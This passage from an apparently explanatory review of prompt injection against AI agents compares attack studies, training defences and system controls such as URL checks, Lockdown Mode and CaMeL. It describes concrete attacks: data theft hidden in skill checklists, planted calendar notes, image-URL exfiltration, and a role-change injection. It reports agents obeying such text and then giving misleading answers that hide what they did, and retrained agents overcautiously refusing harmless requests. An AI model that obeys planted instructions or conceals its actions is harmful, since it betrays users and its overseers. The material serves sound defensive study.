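In the coding test, Saban put the malicious instructions in skill files. One skill hid the theft of private data in a long checklist of ordinary steps and succeeded in all 40 attempts on Sonnet 4.6. The other two methods never worked on this model, so its average of 33.3% is a poor description of its behaviour.

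Saban attributes this to developers training their models heavily against attacks on web pages and much less against malicious skills. That may be true, but an agent is also supposed to follow a skill file, whereas it has no reason to follow unrelated instructions on a web page. Settings and project files, which Nguyen and colleagues used, fall in between because they often contain instructions that a programmer would want the agent to follow. The success rates rise in the same order, from web pages to settings and project files to skills. Researchers would have to place the same text in each location to separate the two explanations.

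#### How the researchers scored the runs

In *INFUSE*, a language model judged whether the attack had influenced the agent's actions or decisions. Nguyen and colleagues also ran a program that looked for concrete traces such as stolen files. The average success rate measured by the program was 15.4%, lower than the judge's. On the best models, however, the program found more successes than the judge did, in 19.6% of runs compared with 12.6% for GPT-5.4, and in 11.4% compared with 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. People who checked a sample of the judge's decisions found that it tended to miss successful attacks.

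Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating Sonnet 4.6's 3.2% as the best result in the study. Their spending limit stopped many of this model's runs before it could finish the user's task or the attacker's.

Saban's finding of zero successes also has limits. Most of the study's 793 runs used older models, and only 158 tested Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 on tasks with several steps. Saban left out the runs for one banking task whose correct answer had changed during the experiment, and those runs included two apparent successes. In one group of 20 attacks on GPT-5.4, the model could do only half of the tasks even without an attack, so some attacks may have failed because it could not carry out steps such as filling in a form. For zero successes in 140 runs, the exact statistical upper limit on the success rate is 2.6%.

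A smaller experiment in the same paper was less reassuring. Saban repeated parts of an earlier test that used images of malicious content. The two models tried to do what the attacker wanted in one of 30 cases with a fake pop-up, but in five of 20 cases with malicious text in the page's own content. In most of those five, the agent tried to visit the attacker's site, but a login page stopped it.

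#### The software around the model

Nguyen and colleagues ran their main test in Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple agent program from another group. They also retried attacks that had succeeded there in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, using the same models and tasks, and only 102 of 456 (22.4%) worked again. Some of that drop may be chance, because a successful attack does not always work twice even in the same software. In the Arena, attacks that had succeeded against Claude and GPT models worked again on the same models at least half the time. Still, the finding means that the 19.6% can't be applied directly to a commercial product.

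On a set of particularly successful attacks, warning the agent in its prompt not to obey instructions in outside content reduced the average success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%. Two guardrail models only reduced it to about 44%. The warning made one of the models noticeably worse at its ordinary tasks, while two others completed more of them.

### A swarm of attacking agents

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind suspected that low attack success rates in recent tests reflected the limits of human attackers more than the strength of the models, so they automated the attacker. Eight teams of two agents searched for text that would make the target call a particular tool. Each agent could test 20 versions. The agents shared notes, looked at one another's best attempts and began with strategies that had worked on an older Gemini model. They also received partial credit when the target called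 the right tool with the wrong details, so they could tell when they were getting close.

In each of the 100 scenarios, the attacker's goal was harmless and unrelated to the user's request. In one, a user books a tutoring session, and the attacker tries to make the agent record a blood pressure reading. A model may refuse to steal a password simply because it recognises theft, so Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals to test whether a model can ignore an instruction that did not come from the user.

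The table shows the results when Gemini 4 Argon played the attacker.

| Model under attack | Scenarios broken within 150 queries | Scenarios broken within 320 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

The 34% for Gemini 4 Argon does not contradict the 0.7% from Google's tests. The swarm got much further mainly because it could keep trying. Even a constant success rate of 0.13% per query would break 34% of the scenarios within 320 queries. The tests used different scenarios, though, so they may not have measured the same level of resistance.

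The three open models at the bottom of the table had almost no resistance to this attack, although they do well on tests of general ability. Companies that use an open model to save money or keep data on their own computers may therefore face a greater risk.

Success also depended on the attacking model. When attacking Gemini 4 Argon, weaker Gemini models succeeded in almost none of the scenarios within 150 queries, and the open models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 succeeded in about 3%. As an attacker, Argon was better at making the unwanted tool call look like a necessary step in the user's task. Google had removed the safety filters from its attacking models, which an outsider renting Argon could not do. This restriction may not protect against future open models, which could become equally good attackers.

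A persistent attacker may succeed more often than in the main results, because Kurakin and colleagues kept the list of strategies fixed during each test. In a separate test on Gemini 3.8 Flash, they started with an empty list. The swarm broke 65% of scenarios within 150 queries when it could not add to the list, and 95% when it could carry successful ideas over to the next scenario.

On the other hand, the main test was run without the defences that Google puts around its models. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes filters that scan web pages and emails before the main model reads them, and fixed rules about which addresses it may open. In a small test with such defences on, a swarm using GLM-5.3 broke six of 80 scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash within 25 queries, compared with about 89% in the main test. The defences probably helped, but the small test also used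 malicious goals and allowed only a sixth as many queries, which may have lowered the success rate too.

A criminal can test versions of a text on their own account and plant the one that worked, though they cannot watch a victim's agent reject hundreds of versions. The planted text may still fail because the victim's request is different or because the model's answers vary.

### Links shown to users

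Nearly all of this evidence concerns harmful or unwanted actions. Nguyen and colleagues' agents ran commands, Kurakin and colleagues counted tool calls, and Saban's browser agents clicked buttons and filled in forms. Most Arena scenarios required both an action and a misleading answer. Only two relied on the answer alone, and the overall rates do not report those two separately.

No current test appears to isolate the ChatGPhish case, where a user asks for a summary and the assistant adds a link the attacker chose. The 2024 coercion experiments counted addresses that models were forced to output, but they used open models that are now obsolete.

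The rates for actions could underestimate the rates for links, because a model that has learned to recognise theft or sabotage may not recognise an extra link as harmful. The swarm's success with harmless goals makes this a serious possibility, but its scoring was too lenient to confirm it. The scoring compared which characters a text contained and ignored their order, so a scrambled web address could have received full marks. The rates for links could also be lower, because settings and project files often contain steps that an agent has to carry out, whereas a request for a summary doesn't require a model to follow instructions on the page.

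The concealment results are the closest available evidence on what models will tell a user. After following an injected instruction, Claude Opus 4.5 also wrote a misleading answer in 24% of cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 53%. But these figures cover only agents that had already followed the injected instruction, and an agent can hide an action just by not mentioning it, whereas an attacker who wants a user to click a malicious link has to get the model to include that link in its answer.

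## Training models to ignore planted instructions, and whether that can suffice

Developers can train a model on examples of planted instructions to leave an attacker's link out of its answer. They have tried ranking instructions by source, marking data with a special format, showing the model good and bad responses, and training it against an automated attacker.

### Ranking instructions by source

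In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank instructions by their source. The system prompt had the highest authority, followed by the user's message. Text from tools, including web pages, had the lowest.

A model that ignored everything below the system prompt would be useless. A customer should be able to ask a car dealer's chatbot to reply in Spanish, but not order it to sell a car for a dollar. The researchers therefore made two kinds of training examples:

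- For instructions that fit together, a language model wrote requests such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, then split them into parts. The researchers put the parts at different levels and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once.
- For instructions that conflict, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one.

In one training example, the system prompt asks for the main verbs in a text. The text tells the model that it is now a greeting bot and must output only "Howdy, partner!". The wanted response is "are, output", which treats the order as text to analyse, and the unwanted response is the greeting.

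For web pages, the researchers used a stricter rule that the model should ignore every instruction it finds. They trained a second model to plant instructions in search results and rewarded it whenever it misled the first. Among other things, the second model learned to write a polite request to include a link to a certain website, which is the simplest form of misdirection attack. The researchers then trained the first model to give its original answer, without the link.

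Training improved resistance on all the main tests, by up to 63%, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training. Describing the ranking in the system prompt, without any training, helped much less. The trained model sometimes refused harmless requests that looked like attacks. Wallace and colleagues expected that powerful attacks would still succeed.

The rule for web pages is too simple for a coding agent, which has to follow some of the instructions in a project's files. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes training with a finer, five-level instruction hierarchy, in which more serious violations count for more.

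A ranking also fails if the software gives a text the wrong rank. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training makes a model give more weight to any text with a privileged label, so correct labelling becomes a security requirement. When Codex treated a stranger's file in the Downloads folder as project instructions, better training of this kind might have made it obey the file more reliably.

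### Marking the data and training on preferences

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares prompt injection to an old flaw in the telephone network. Payphones signalled that a caller had hung up by sending a 2,600-hertz tone over the same line that carried the voice. A toy whistle from a cereal box made the same tone, so people could blow it into the receiver and call for free. Phone companies fixed this by sending the control signals over a separate channel.

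StruQ imitates that solution in three steps:

1. Reserved tokens mark where the instructions end and the data begins.
2. A filter deletes these tokens from the data, so that an attacker cannot forge the boundary.
3. During training, the model sees examples with extra instructions in the data and learns to ignore them.

Hand-written attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time against StruQ. GCG, the search method that produced the Chinese characters in the translation example, still succeeded 58% of the time on a Llama model, down from 97%.

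Two of StruQ's four developers, working with a new group, came to think that the training objective was partly to blame. In *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024), they note that StruQ only makes the wanted response more likely. If $x$ is a prompt with an injection and $y_w$ the wanted response, StruQ minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(y_w \mid x)$$

In the verb example, this raises the probability of the list of verbs. It does not specifically lower the probability of the greeting, because the model could write countless other responses whose probability might fall instead. SecAlign shows the model both responses and trains it to prefer one to the other. The method, direct preference optimisation, minimises

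$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(c\log\frac{p(y_w \mid x)}{p_0(y_w \mid x)} - c\log\frac{p(y_l \mid x)}{p_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y_l$ is the unwanted response, $p_0$ is the model before this training, $c$ is a positive constant, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the list of verbs becomes more likely than before and the greeting less likely. Nobody has to label the examples by hand, since the response to the planted instruction is always the wrong one.

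SecAlign's training used only two simple kinds of injection, but hand-written attacks never succeeded against it in the researchers' tests. Optimised attacks mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time, under a quarter of their success rate against StruQ.

This protection depended on the attack's method. Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, used the model's weights to find text that drew its attention to the planted instruction. They added at most 25 tokens before the instruction, after it or both, compared with 20 in the original tests. The attacks succeeded 75% of the time on SecAlign's version of Mistral and 57% on its version of Llama 3.

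### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations published a much broader test, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). They attacked 12 defences, some meant to stop jailbreaks and the rest prompt injection. Most had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations.

- Three relied on training: StruQ, Meta SecAlign (a later, 70-billion-parameter version of SecAlign) and Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks.
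- Four were filters, separate programs that flag suspicious text: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- Three changed the prompt. Spotlighting adds markers that separate trusted from untrusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, and RPO adds wording optimised against jailbreaks.
- Two used a test hidden from the attacker. Data Sentinel checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading the suspicious text. MELON runs the agent again with a different task and looks for tool calls that occur in both runs.

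The attacks all worked by proposing a text, scoring the result and revising the best attempts. In the gradient attack, GCG chose the revisions. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model wrote the texts and learned from its scores. In the search attack, a language model rewrote promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario. In the fourth attack, people wrote the texts.

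None of the training defences withstood attack. The reinforcement-learning attack made StruQ output a chosen phrase in every case the researchers tried, usually with text that imitated a system prompt. Attacks on Meta SecAlign succeeded in 96% of scenarios, compared with the 2% its developers had reported, and Circuit Breakers failed 100% of the time.

The table covers the defences that work with any model. The test was AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which agents handle everyday tasks such as email and travel bookings. The rates are shares of 80 scenarios.

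| Defence | Type | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 56% |
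| MELON | Hidden test | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, but the search succeeded in three quarters of the scenarios. Testing only the fixed attack would therefore have made the model look safe. Spotlighting and PIGuard noticeably reduced the search's success rate, although Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would have raised it again. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

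The attackers had help that a criminal would normally lack, such as seeing a filter's verdict and confidence score after each attempt when they attacked one. But the texts that worked suggest a problem that withholding this help would not solve. Many contained no order to ignore the user and looked like information about how to do the task. In one, a note in a calendar entry claimed that the list of participants was provisional and that the final list could be requested by email from a certain address. A filter that blocked such notes would also block genuine ones.

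For the human attack, the researchers held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it responded to their text. Together they beat all 40 challenges. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, at least one person succeeded in every one, while the program succeeded in 69%. Only three people tried all 29, and the best of them succeeded in 75%.

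Some defences made individual attempts harder. In the scenario with MELON, the share of successful submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode fell from 11.1% to 0.4%. But with PromptGuard, the share for Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. A filter is unlikely to make a model easier to fool, so the rise probably reflects who took part and how much they had practised.

### Practising against an automated attacker

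Nasr and colleagues see a parallel with image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed and researchers got lasting gains only when they searched for new attacks during training. Developers of language models now do something similar. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company uses reinforcement learning to train a model to attack the agent in its Atlas browser. Before settling on an attack, the attacking model can test it in a simulator and read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders cannot see.

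One of its attacks was an email with hidden instructions to send the user's boss a resignation letter. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the letter. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on such attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

A developer who trains this way needs the attacking model to find new tricks. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when the attacking model mostly repeats old ones. The study used two published attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on small open models. Each program attacked 560 training tasks and saved every injection that worked. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282.

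The researchers then retrained the model on each collection and tested it on 40 new tasks with three attacks not used in its training. One attack was a fixed text, and the other two could try about 250 versions per task. The most successful attack worked on 19 of the 40 tasks after reinforcement learning on PISmith's larger collection, and on 11 after the same training on RL-Hammer's collection.

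He and colleagues tested a second model and a second training method, in which the model imitates correct behaviour. The table adds the results for their own attack program, PIPETTE-Red. It shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful attack broke.

| Model and retraining method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
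| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's collection was larger for both models and gave weaker protection in three of the four comparisons. The evidence for this pattern is weak, because two of the three differences are only one or two tasks, and even the gap between 19 and 11 would not be statistically significant in a standard test for two independent samples. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* reports that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected Qwen model, so the rates describe known weak spots.

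PIPETTE-Red's collections were the largest, with 8,299 injections for Qwen and 2,112 for Llama, and they protected best in all four comparisons, so size itself was not the problem. He and colleagues think they protected better because their injections were more varied. Once an attack program finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can earn rewards by rewording that trick thousands of times. RL-Hammer and PISmith both encourage variety, but they measure it by wording. PIPETTE-Red uses a language model to identify the trick behind each successful attack and gives a larger reward when the tricks already on its list don't explain the attack.

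Retraining can also make an agent too cautious to complete ordinary tasks. Imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks cut Llama's completion rate on ordinary tasks from 40% to 15%. The full PIPETTE method avoids this by rewarding individual tokens. It compares each token's probability when the model is instructed to ignore the injection with its probability when the model is instructed to obey it. This identifies which part of a response went wrong, which a single score for the whole task does not. With this method, both small models completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before.

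In a further test on the same 40 tasks, adaptive attacks succeeded on zero to four tasks per model against three models retrained with PIPETTE. The most vulnerable was GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model whose original training already included the instruction hierarchy. Before the retraining, the stronger attack had succeeded against it on 37 of the 40.

However, a model with only four billion parameters wrote these attacks. They succeeded on at most 12.5% of the tasks against a small version of Meta SecAlign, while Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write attacks that succeeded in 96% of scenarios against the large version. The models and tasks differed, but a stronger attacker might also do much better against PIPETTE.

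### The argument that no complete fix exists

The repeated failure of published defences could mean that researchers have not yet found the right method. There is also an argument that no method of training can fully solve the problem:

1. Instructions and data reach the model through one channel, as a single sequence of tokens.
2. Training makes an unwanted output less likely, but leaves it some probability.
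3. Attackers choose their text after the developer has fixed the defence, and they can keep trying.
4. Some text will therefore get past the defence, and an attacker can eventually find it.

David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable, because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". An ordinary program that an attacker tricks into misusing its permissions can be fixed, but he argues that this weakness is part of how a language model works.

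Geiping and colleagues found in 2024 that they could force language models to produce almost any output. They therefore advised developers to treat every output based on a user's input as insecure, and wrote that "there might be no fix for this". In December 2025 OpenAI, which has commercial reasons to be optimistic, compared prompt injection to online scams and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

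All three statements are hedged, and the argument is not a proof. The claim about remaining probability is trivially true, because a model gives every token a probability above zero. But that matters only if an attacker can raise the probability by choosing the right text. Wolf and colleagues' theorem guarantees that such a text exists, but only under further assumptions, so the argument depends mainly on experiments such as those of Geiping, Nasr and their colleagues.

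#### Could a model have two channels?

StruQ is designed to put instructions and data in separate channels. Its filter guarantees that an attacker cannot forge the reserved tokens. But the model still receives everything as one sequence and has to learn from examples what the tokens mean, and Nasr and colleagues exploited that learned part. Wallace and colleagues suggested changing the model itself, for instance by building each message's rank into the numbers that represent its tokens, which might enforce the separation more strictly.

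Even if two perfectly separated channels stopped a document from giving orders, the document could still mislead a model with false information, because a summary has to depend on the document and an agent has to use what it reads. An agent that never obeyed an order from a calendar entry might still believe the false note about the list of participants and decide for itself to send the email.

#### Falling success rates

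Models have become much harder to attack. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* reports an attack success rate of about 1% against Claude Opus 4.5 with its safeguards, when an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. Newer models have done even better on several tests.

According to this reply, the remaining probability is too small to matter. An attacker has about a one in 3 × 10³⁸ chance of guessing a 128-bit encryption key on the first try, and nobody considers that a flaw. If training could make successful injections that rare, there would be no point in objecting that the probability was not zero.

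Current models are far from that point. A swarm of AI agents attacking Gemini 4 Argon, one of the most resistant models of late 2026, succeeded in a third of the scenarios within 320 queries. Encryption also rests on the difficulty of a defined mathematical problem, whereas a model's measured attack success rate covers only the attacks that someone has tried. Nasr and colleagues write that a test can at best fail to show that a defence is broken.

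#### The cost of an attack

A second reply is that the attacker does not have the last move or unlimited attempts. OpenAI keeps attacking its own agent, retraining it and releasing new versions, so a planted instruction that works today may fail next month. Its researchers can also see the model's weights and reasoning, which gives them an advantage over outsiders. Criminals have limited time and money, and many will choose an easier target.

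Training does make attacks harder. In the scenarios that the search attack broke, it needed a median of 14 queries against an ordinary Llama model and 37 against Meta SecAlign, which is built on the same model. However, an attacker can still make 37 queries very easily. This added difficulty also doesn't help a company that runs an open model on its own computers and rarely updates it, because an attacker can download the same weights and practise for as long as necessary.

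#### Security without certainty

The strongest reply is to accept all the premises, and even the conclusion that some attack will always get through, but reject the unstated assumption that a defence has to be complete to be good enough. Banks tolerate some fraud, and spam filters are useful even though they miss some spam.

Suppose a company's agents read 10,000 web pages a day, and one page in 100,000 contains an injection, as in the web scan described earlier. The agents would encounter about 37 injections a year. If half of these succeeded, the company would have about 18 incidents a year, compared with roughly one every three years if 1% succeeded. For many uses, the lower rate would be an acceptable risk and a very good result for training.

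The calculation changes when a criminal targets the company. If he sends its agents 1,000 malicious emails, about ten would succeed at the same 1% success rate, and one may be enough. Whether training suffices therefore depends on what the agent can do. A company might accept an occasional bad link in a summary but not an occasional transfer of its savings to a stranger. David C similarly advises against using a language model at all if the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk. He recommends relying mainly on limits enforced outside the model, which still apply after an injection has succeeded.

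## Limiting what a manipulated output can do

Even if planted instructions sometimes work, a company can still prevent most of the harm. The manipulated output has no effect until an application displays it, a tool carries it out or a person follows it, and the company can intervene at each of these points.

| Control | Recipient it protects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Not rendering untrusted links and images | The application and the reader | Phone numbers, bank details and false claims in plain text |
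| Checking an address before it opens | The reader or the browsing tool | New scam sites, and trusted sites where strangers can store data |
| Restricting network access | Tools that send requests | False answers, and leaks through permitted services |
| Limiting permissions, or planning before reading untrusted data | Tools and downstream models | False data, and misuse of the remaining permissions |
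| Asking a person to approve | Tools | Approval out of habit |

### Trusted addresses

In 2025, Sasi Levi and the security company Noma found a way to steal customer data from Agentforce, Salesforce's system of business agents. Companies that use Salesforce can put a public contact form on their website, and the researchers wrote instructions in one. When an employee asked the agent about the entry, the agent added a picture to its answer. The picture's URL contained other customers' email addresses, which went to the researchers' server when the application loaded the picture.

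Salesforce already loaded pictures only from approved domains. But Willison reports that one of these domains had expired, so the researchers simply registered it.

Salesforce corrected the list and introduced a stricter rule. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reports that from 8 September 2025, agents could use only external domains that the customer's administrator had approved. The rule covers links as well as pictures, so it also protects an employee who might click a malicious link.

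The rule's protection depends on which sites are on the list. PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* advises administrators not to use a wildcard to approve a whole group of sites if strangers can publish on any of them. Even a single reputable domain can be a problem. Willison describes an attack on the email assistant Superhuman, which allowed images from Google's document site. Google Forms runs on the same site and stores data sent in a web request, so an attacker could collect the contents of a victim's emails in a form they had set up. Anthropic's Cowork agent had a similar weakness. It could contact Anthropic's servers, and researchers got it to upload the user's files there, to an account they controlled.

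OpenAI decided against relying on a list of trusted sites because many reputable sites can redirect a visitor to another site, and because a strict list would cause so many warnings that people would learn to click through them (*Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link*, 2026).

Instead, OpenAI checks the exact address. A separate program, which has no access to anyone's conversations, explores the public web and records the addresses it finds. ChatGPT can open these automatically. An address that contains a user's private data will almost never be among them, because the model has only just created it. If an address hasn't been recorded, the agent has to try another site, or the user sees a warning with the full address and decides whether to open it.

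The check protects the user's data from the browsing tool, but it doesn't protect a reader from scams, since the list may well include a public phishing page. OpenAI says the rule does not make a page's content trustworthy. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* concludes that the problem isn't solved but that attacks have become more complex.

Anthropic lets Claude's fetch tool open an address that the user supplied or a search returned, but not one that Claude composed itself. Willison points out that this rule is weak in applications that paste untrusted text into the user's message, because the tool then treats the attacker's addresses as the user's. In 2026, a researcher found another gap in the rule, and Anthropic closed it.

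### Checking links for the reader

An application can also remove doubtful links from an answer before anyone sees them. Glean's *Untrusted URL monitoring* describes a check that keeps a link if the user supplied it, a trusted tool returned it, or its domain is on a trusted list. Any other link counts as invented or from an untrusted source, and the company can have it removed.

Such a check would catch a link that a stranger had planted in an email, and many of the addresses that models make up. It would have stopped the false security alert in the ChatGPhish attack from linking anywhere, as long as the company did not count web pages as a trusted source. But if the company trusts its search tool, the check will also let through any scam page that the tool finds. *Scam2Prompt* recommends a blocklist, which can catch some of those pages but will miss sites that criminals have just set up.

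A trained filter could in principle recognise a new malicious address by its form. Kong and colleagues built one, called URLGuard, for *MalURLBench*, their collection of disguised addresses. They started with the 7B chat version of Llama 2, which had accepted nearly all the malicious addresses, and trained it on only 280 examples, half malicious and half normal. The malicious examples all came from the online shopping scenario, and they tested the filter on the other nine scenarios.

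On average, the share of malicious addresses that the model accepted fell from about 98% to 17%. In seven scenarios it fell to 14% or less, and in four of those to zero. The filter still accepted 61% of malicious addresses in the music scenario and 70% in the weather scenario.

The improvement is large partly because the original model performed poorly. Without special training, GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted only 14.1% of the benchmark's original addresses. Kong and colleagues tested URLGuard only on malicious addresses, so their results do not show how many genuine links it would reject. They say they have not tested it on other kinds of attack.

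### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is a setting that restricts ChatGPT's contact with external systems. It is meant for people at unusual risk, such as executives and security teams. According to *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June.

In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT reads saved copies of web pages, so its browsing sends no request to an attacker's server. It cannot fetch pictures from the web or download files for analysis. The setting also turns off agent mode and deep research, and blocks network access for code that ChatGPT writes in its Canvas editor. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so an attacker cannot remove them by manipulating the model.

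Willison approves of this approach because it removes one part of the lethal trifecta, the ability to send data out. He adds that the setting's existence implies that ChatGPT does not reliably prevent such data theft without it.

According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, an injection can still affect ChatGPT's answer when the setting is on. An uploaded file or a saved copy of a web page may contain a planted instruction. If the instruction is to give a false phone number for the user's bank, ChatGPT can put that number in its answer without sending anything to anyone. OpenAI's listed restrictions don't include ordinary links either, so a reader could still click on a malicious one.

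Data can also still leak in some ways when Lockdown Mode is on. In a company's workspace, the administrator decides which connected apps stay available. OpenAI advises against letting ChatGPT write to an app if an attacker might see the result, for instance in a public software project. Lockdown Mode does not affect network access in Codex. OpenAI has not published how often attacks on ChatGPT succeed with Lockdown Mode on.

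### Planning before reading untrusted data

Lockdown Mode takes tools away from everyone who uses it. A design called CaMeL, published in 2025, lets an agent keep its tools but prevents untrusted text from deciding how the agent uses them. It builds on an idea that Willison proposed in 2023. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Julie a summary of all job applicants:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request and a description of the tools. It writes a short program that gets the applicants' records, has them summarised and sends the summary to Julie.
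2. Ordinary software runs the program. It gets the records and stores them without showing them to the planning model.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the records and writes the summary.
4. Before each tool call, the software can check where the data came from and whether the recipient is allowed to have it.
5. The messaging tool sends the summary to Julie.

If an applicant has hidden an instruction to email all the records to a stranger, it may mislead the second model, but that model cannot send email. The planning model could have added an email to the program, but the instruction never reaches it. CaMeL protects Julie much less well than it protects the tools, because the second model might still copy a malicious link into the summary, and she would receive that link from a colleague's assistant.

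#### Security and lost usefulness

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in multi-agent systems, using 949 attacks on each of five models. With CaMeL on every agent, the average attack success rate per attempt fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of this drop came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No attack worked on GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, and the researchers think this may be because the benchmark's attacks are weak.

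In a separate test with 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the loss was 13.4 points. Most failures occurred because the planning model has to write the whole program before the data is read. If a record is incomplete, an ordinary agent can look elsewhere, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allows for that case.

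All the attacks that still succeeded crossed from one agent to another. In the researchers' demonstration, a coordinating agent included the summary of the applicants in its message to a notification agent. Although each agent followed its own rules correctly, the notification agent's planning model treated the whole message, including the attacker's instruction, as the user's request and added a step to email a stranger.

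Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving messages between agents a separate field for untrusted data, which the receiving planning model cannot read. None of the attacks succeeded after that, and the share of completed maintenance tasks fell by only another 3.2 percentage points. Untrusted data can still determine which of the program's planned branches the agent takes. The software can also lose track of some indirect effects of untrusted data, and the guarantee does not cover those effects.

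#### Adaptive attacks and harder tasks

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against an attacker that could see only whether each attempt succeeded. The attacker used a language model to revise the injection up to six times. PIGuard, a filter that had stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, let through 28.0% of the revised ones. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but on four of the five models it reduced performance on ordinary tasks more than any other defence.

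Attacks succeed partly because users often leave decisions to the material that the agent reads. Without a defence, fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 43.3% of cases when the user had specified the whole task, and in 87.5% when the user had left the action open, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. An agent that follows a fixed plan is safer here, but it cannot take on an unexpected task from the list, so a user who wants that flexibility has to give up some protection.

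Other designs restrict tools without requiring a complete plan, but how much they reduce task completion depends heavily on the task. Progent, which limits tool calls to a policy based on the user's request, lowered completion rates by at most 7 points in Ma and colleagues' main tests. On more open-ended tasks, it cut GPT-4o-mini's completion rate from 46.7% to 6.7%. ROPE, a design by some of the same researchers, allows a sensitive value, such as the recipient of a payment, only if the value can be traced to the user. With ROPE, GPT-4o-mini still completed 43.3% of the open-ended tasks, and the success rate of adaptive attacks fell from 59.1% to 2.9%.

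*INFUSE* reports less success with agents that type commands. It tested a simplified control, based on CaMeL, that checked commands against a policy derived from the user's request, and found no clear reduction in successful attacks. This is not evidence against the full version of CaMeL, which it did not test. Progent also gave no clear protection, and it reduced usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of four models. A command line is hard to restrict because a single tool can do almost anything. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than simpler defences based on prompts or filters.

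#### False data in a correct plan

An attacker can also supply false data without changing the plan. If the program finds a supplier's account number and pays the bill, the attacker can steal the money by supplying a different number. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested such attacks. Some imitated the markers that separate one piece of data from the next, so that the model without tools extracted the wrong value.

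Separating the two models reduced the attack success rate from 49.1% to 25.0%. Adding rules about where data could go lowered it to 23.1%. The rate fell to zero when the software also tracked indirect influence, such as an untrusted value that determines which branch of the program runs. The researchers had extended the rules to cover the final answer to the user, where malicious links can appear. They warn that writing a complete set of rules is much harder outside a test.

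### The Agents Rule of Two

A developer who cannot rebuild an agent around CaMeL can instead limit which powers it has at the same time. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties:

- The agent processes untrustworthy inputs.
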